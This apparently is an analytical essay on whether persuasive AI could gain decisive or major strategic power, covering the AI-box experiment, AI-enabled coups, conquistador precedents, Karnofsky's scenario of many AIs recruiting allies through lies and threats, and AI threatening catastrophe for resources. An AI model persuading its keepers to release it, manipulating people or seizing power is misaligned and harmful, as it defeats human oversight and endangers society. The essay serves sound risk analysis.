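| Seizing a state | A few people who control its forces | One country | Mass refusal, rival officers or foreign states |
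| Winning an election | Millions of voters | A friendly government | Courts, legislatures or the next election |
| Disarming the world | Most people in every armed country | No armed opponents | Very little, if the change lasts |

In the most famous test, a person playing an AI tries to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky proposed the test in 2002 while arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe if it could communicate only by text, since its keepers could always refuse to release it. He offered to play the AI himself in a private online chat lasting at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper if they did not let him out. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

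According to *AI-Box Experiment*, an online account of the games, people then offered him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them too. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped in 2005 and said losing had turned him into something he didn't like.

Yudkowsky's rules, written after the first two games, ban real bribes and threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper can use any argument, or none, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The gatekeeper decides alone whether to release the AI and can't consult friends or a committee. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

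A human played the "AI" in every one of these games, so the wins are evidence that some gatekeepers can fail against merely human persuasion, but not of how often they would. Even if the players had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample was far from random, since Yudkowsky chose people who supported confining AI and couldn't imagine giving in. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

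Because of the secrecy, no one can check whether a real AI could have used the same arguments. For instance, a player might open the box to make other people take the danger more seriously, but a real gatekeeper would have no such reason. The stakes were also much lower in the game. Russell gave up $10 by releasing a man from an imaginary box, whereas a real gatekeeper might fear for their life. Later games between other people have gone both ways, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a loss by a player in Russell's role.

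The game is in some ways harder than a real escape. Yudkowsky points out that if security were lax enough, an AI could get out by persuading a night janitor who has a mobile phone. The game is also easier in some ways, because real gatekeepers can end the conversation and may need a second person to approve the release. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers who could report secret approaches to one another, but said he didn't have time to run them.

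Escaping confinement would also matter less today than it seemed to in 2002, because companies now routinely connect their AI systems to the internet. An AI with internet access still needs money, computers or human help before it has any lead worth protecting, and its developers may be able to shut it down.

### Persuading the few people who control a state

A coup comes much closer to decisive power. Traditionally, coup leaders needed many people to cooperate or at least stay out of the way. Soldiers could refuse to shoot, and officials to carry out orders. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups by doing the work of those people.

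"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders might replace human staff with AIs that are loyal to them personally, somebody might build secret loyalties into AI systems that the government or army relies on, and a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is good at weapons design, strategy, hacking or persuasion. The argument is mainly about people who already have some power using AI to get more, and persuasion is a small part of it.

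But automation also makes persuasion easier by reducing the number of people who have to agree. If a coup needs 50 officers and each has an independent 90 percent chance of joining, the chance that they all join is only about half a percent. If machines do most of their work and the coup needs only three officers, the chance is about 73 percent. A government can therefore become easier to overthrow as it automates, even if AI gets no better at persuading people.

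If a leader seized power with AI, it isn't obvious which of them would be in charge afterwards. The leader would have to trust the AI with the army, and by then might have no human forces capable of taking the army back. An AI that wanted power for itself might therefore have little reason to stop an ambitious general, and some reason to encourage one.

Bostrom describes a problem that human conspirators can't avoid but an AI might. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power together, 35 of the 60 could later get rid of the other 25, and so on. Each conspirator has a reason to respect the existing rules, since the next purge might include them. A single AI with one set of goals doesn't face this risk, though copies of an AI might if they didn't trust one another.

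*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each gained control of a country, an AI slightly more persuasive than the best humans could presumably help someone do the same. It could support many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and wait years for a crisis. The essay also suggests that the head of an AI company would be an easier target, since the company's models write software that runs almost everywhere and could insert spyware into it.

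The essay replies to a friend who thinks there is something like an efficient market for power. In an efficient market, obvious bargains soon disappear because other people buy them. Similarly, if a new method of gaining influence works, rivals copy it and the public learns to recognize it. The essay answers that this market has failed before, especially in times of crisis, when revolutions were common and some dictators kept power for life.

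The dictators are good evidence that one person can come to control a state, but not that persuasion was the main reason, and they are poor evidence about controlling the world. Coalitions of other countries defeated both Napoleon and Hitler, and could defeat an AI's chosen dictator too unless the AI had some further advantage. The essay replies that a dictator can order people to build weapons and infrastructure, and that with enough of those the AI might no longer need people. That may be right, but then the lasting advantage again comes from technology.

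A reader of the essay questions how soon an AI could become more persuasive than the best humans. Persuasion helped our ancestors survive and reproduce for a very long time, so evolution may already have made us quite good at it. Advanced mathematics gave them no such advantage, which may be why machines can overtake us there more easily. The argument is strongest for the long relationships that politicians and cult leaders build, which the contests with debaters didn't test.

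### Persuading voters, or everyone

Elections require an AI to influence far more people and give it much less in return. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence could take power by hijacking politics, manipulating financial markets or biasing the flow of information, but he thinks these routes may be "unnecessarily slow" compared with building its own machinery. An AI that waited four years for the next vote would also give its rivals time to catch up.

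Persuading the whole world is the only one of the four tasks in which influence alone might be decisive. Bostrom imagines a leading power so far ahead that it could persuade other countries to disarm with an extremely effective propaganda campaign about the benefits of global unity. He isn't sure there would be a good moral objection if the aim were a fair world government that benefited everybody.

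Such a campaign would have to work almost everywhere. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and if eight of them disarmed, the ninth would have a monopoly. The last country to be persuaded would probably be one whose government controlled the media and kept the campaign out. An AI that already controlled that government could keep its weapons and would need to persuade only the other eight countries to disarm. Controlling one state and influencing the rest might therefore be a more realistic route to decisive power than persuading all of humanity.

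### Whether the conquistadors are a precedent

The main historical case that a small lead can be decisive comes from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and captured the capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at a meeting he had promised to attend peacefully. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men.

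The conquerors had better weapons, but not unbeatable ones. Some Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Kokotajlo thinks their other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, probably because Europeans had more experience of arriving in strange countries and taking them over. He concludes that an AI might only need to be as far ahead of its opponents as Cortés was of his, and might not need miraculous technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

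*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, first given as a talk, describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to win a larger battle. Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. On this view, an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which has an AI adviser and later discovers that the adviser is in charge.

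Others doubt that the conquests show what a small advantage can do, because disease played a large part in them. In the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox was the main cause of the Spanish victories. It killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths started a civil war. Within a few years it may have killed 60 to 90 percent of the population. Barnett added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

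Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, and that Cortés had seized the emperor and found allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. The invaders were also vastly outnumbered even after a terrible epidemic. If the Inca empire had ten million people and lost 90 percent of them, about 6,000 would have remained for each of Pizarro's soldiers. Barnett answered that an epidemic like that weakens a society by more than the loss of population, because its leaders are dead, many survivors are sick, and nobody understands why. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests might require "times of chaos", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

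Barnett seems right that comparing population sizes is misleading, since a society's ability to resist depends on its organisation. But Kokotajlo can accept this and still point to a worrying precedent, because an AI could wait for a crisis or help to cause one. The objection about disease more seriously weakens the claim that diplomacy was the decisive advantage.

Local allies are a problem for the same claim. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one person offered the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, and another objected that far more than a few hundred men had done the fighting. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI would have human allies too. That is a fair reply about numbers, but it doesn't settle which side was using the other. Many of the peoples of Mexico were already enemies and looking for help against one another,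 and the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, may have thought they had recruited him.

The Spanish eventually broke their treaties and ruled the whole region, but direct control took a long time. At first they worked through local rulers and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In Peru, they needed about forty years to put down the last resistance from the Inca state. An AI that relied on human allies might likewise spend decades in a position that those allies could still reverse.

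The sources also favour the conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, observes that Spanish accounts recast an exploitative conquest as a just war. Cortés was writing to a king whose officials he had disobeyed, so he had reason to make himself look loyal and brilliant. He may have invented or exaggerated some of the cunning that makes the story a good precedent for AI.

Success was also less regular than three famous victories suggest. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, had a larger force and lost. He landed in Florida in 1528 with similar weapons and experience of conquest. Roughly 300 men marched inland with him, and four of them survived. Kokotajlo mentions that several expeditions failed, but explains this partly by the lack of other large empires to conquer. A large empire helped an invader in one way, because it had a ruler to kidnap and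 subjects who already paid tribute.

The precedents therefore support the premise that a small group can gain a lasting lead with some luck and modest superiority in several things at once, but not the idea that persuasion is enough. Cortés's cannon made his promises worth more, and the cannon would have been useless without the allies he gained through those promises. Conquerors also didn't always keep the places they conquered. Afonso's rivals at the Portuguese court got him demoted despite his victories.

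### Whether greater ability brings proportional power

Ernest Davis's elephant-and-mouse objection applies to all these arguments. *Superintelligence 8* also quotes his complaint that Bostrom attributes humanity's enormous power to a small increase in brain size, while ignoring the much larger increase that came before humans appeared and had no such effect. If power grew in proportion to intelligence, our early ape ancestors should already have been very powerful.

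Davis is right that nobody can infer an AI's power from its intelligence or its score in a persuasion test. But his example suggests that power can jump when an ability crosses a threshold, which could make a small improvement more dangerous. Persuasion can work the same way. If a committee of five decides by majority, an AI that reliably persuades three members controls the vote and one that persuades only two does not, though researchers would measure a modest improvement between the two systems.

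In the reading group's discussion, Grace suggested that humans' advantage may have come from storing and sharing knowledge rather than from general intelligence. If so, an AI's ability to copy itself and share what it learns might matter more than its individual intelligence. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, similarly argued that AIs no more capable than humans could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year.

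In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit human allies with lies, threats and sincere promises of good treatment, and use these allies to get money, equipment and a safe place for their computers. None of the AIs has to be an exceptional persuader, because there are enough of them to approach many people and use whoever agrees. This is the accomplice case on a much larger scale. The argument depends mainly on the claims that the AIs would act together and that humans wouldn't stop them in time.

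The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman challenged both parts of that claim in 2022. They thought AI would have its greatest advantage in tasks with short-term goals and clear feedback, such as writing code or proving a theorem. Humans could use AIs for those tasks while making the long-term plans themselves, so an AI with long-term plans of its own would face humans with AI tools instead of unaided humans. They also doubted that extra intelligence helps much with long-term strategy, because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead and the most successful leaders of companies and countries aren't usually the most intelligent people in them.

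This is a strong objection to comparisons with humanity as it was before AI. It applies to persuasion too. Winning someone's agreement in a chat is a short-term task with clear feedback, and an AI could be unbeatable at it yet no better than a good politician at keeping a coalition together for ten years, a long-term task without clear feedback.

But the objection depends on the tools staying loyal and independent of the attacker. A person who wants to understand a tool's advice before acting will also be slower than an AI that acts on its own. People could remove that delay by letting their tools act without approval, but they would give up part of the control they were trying to protect. If AIs become better than people at long-term planning, the division of labour that Barak and Edelman describe will protect people less.

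In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason to expect opponents to respond in time. He thought a project would need a sudden and unexpected jump in ability to gain a decisive advantage. If the change were gradual, others would see it coming, and a company that became economically dominant would be more likely to have its property confiscated than to take everybody else's. He made an exception for cases where one resource suddenly became far more valuable, because a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then have 90 percent.

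Persuasion could become that resource only if one AI improved at it much faster than the others. So far, several companies' models have improved at roughly the same time, which favours Christiano's more reassuring case. But an AI might also use persuasion to slow the response. It could make its opponents distrust one another, or convince an official to delay a warning for a few days, without having to win them over. If its plan needed only that much more time, moderately persuasive arguments could be enough.

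Persuasive AI could also do irreversible damage even if no AI seeks power. People might use it on themselves and their own groups to make true believers more committed and harder to dissuade. The groups with the best tools would grow, and society as a whole might become worse at noticing and solving problems, including problems with AI. The point of no return could then come years before any takeover, without anyone noticing at the time.

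Small persuasive effects could create this danger by building up over many years, but it is very speculative. Defences would improve too, and the printing press and radio spread knowledge as well as fanaticism. More importantly for decisive power, nobody would hold the advantage unless one company, government or AI controlled the tools. Otherwise, society could be confused and divided without anyone controlling it, though this would give someone else a good opportunity to take control.

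### A lower bar than control of the world

Complete control of the world is a very high standard for judging whether persuasion is dangerous. In a 2018 book chapter, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala proposed a lower one, which he called a major strategic advantage. An AI has it if its technology and other advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He set the benchmark for catastrophe at ten million deaths, about twenty times the minimum toll of the Rwandan genocide.

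The lower standard changes two of the premises. The AI no longer needs an irreversible lead, because the deaths it causes are permanent even if humanity defeats it a week later. Its opponents also have to respond before the damage occurs, whereas an AI seeking control of the world would have to keep defeating them afterwards. An AI could therefore have a major strategic advantage while being far too weak to control the world.

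For most safety decisions, the baseline should therefore be the particular people an AI would need to persuade and the safeguards around them, not the combined resistance of humanity. This is much like Bostrom's standard for influence targets. An AI that can't steer even one country might still persuade the few people who could release a dangerous pathogen or disable a power grid. A contest with champion debaters would be useful evidence, but a direct test of whether trained staff refuse dangerous requests would be better.

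A major strategic advantage could also lead to a decisive one. An AI that could cause a catastrophe might threaten to do so unless governments gave it more computers or stopped building rival AIs. But a threat would end the AI's secrecy and give everyone a reason to cooperate against it. Whether the threat worked might depend on how quickly the AI could carry it out and whether people believed it would leave them alone once they complied.
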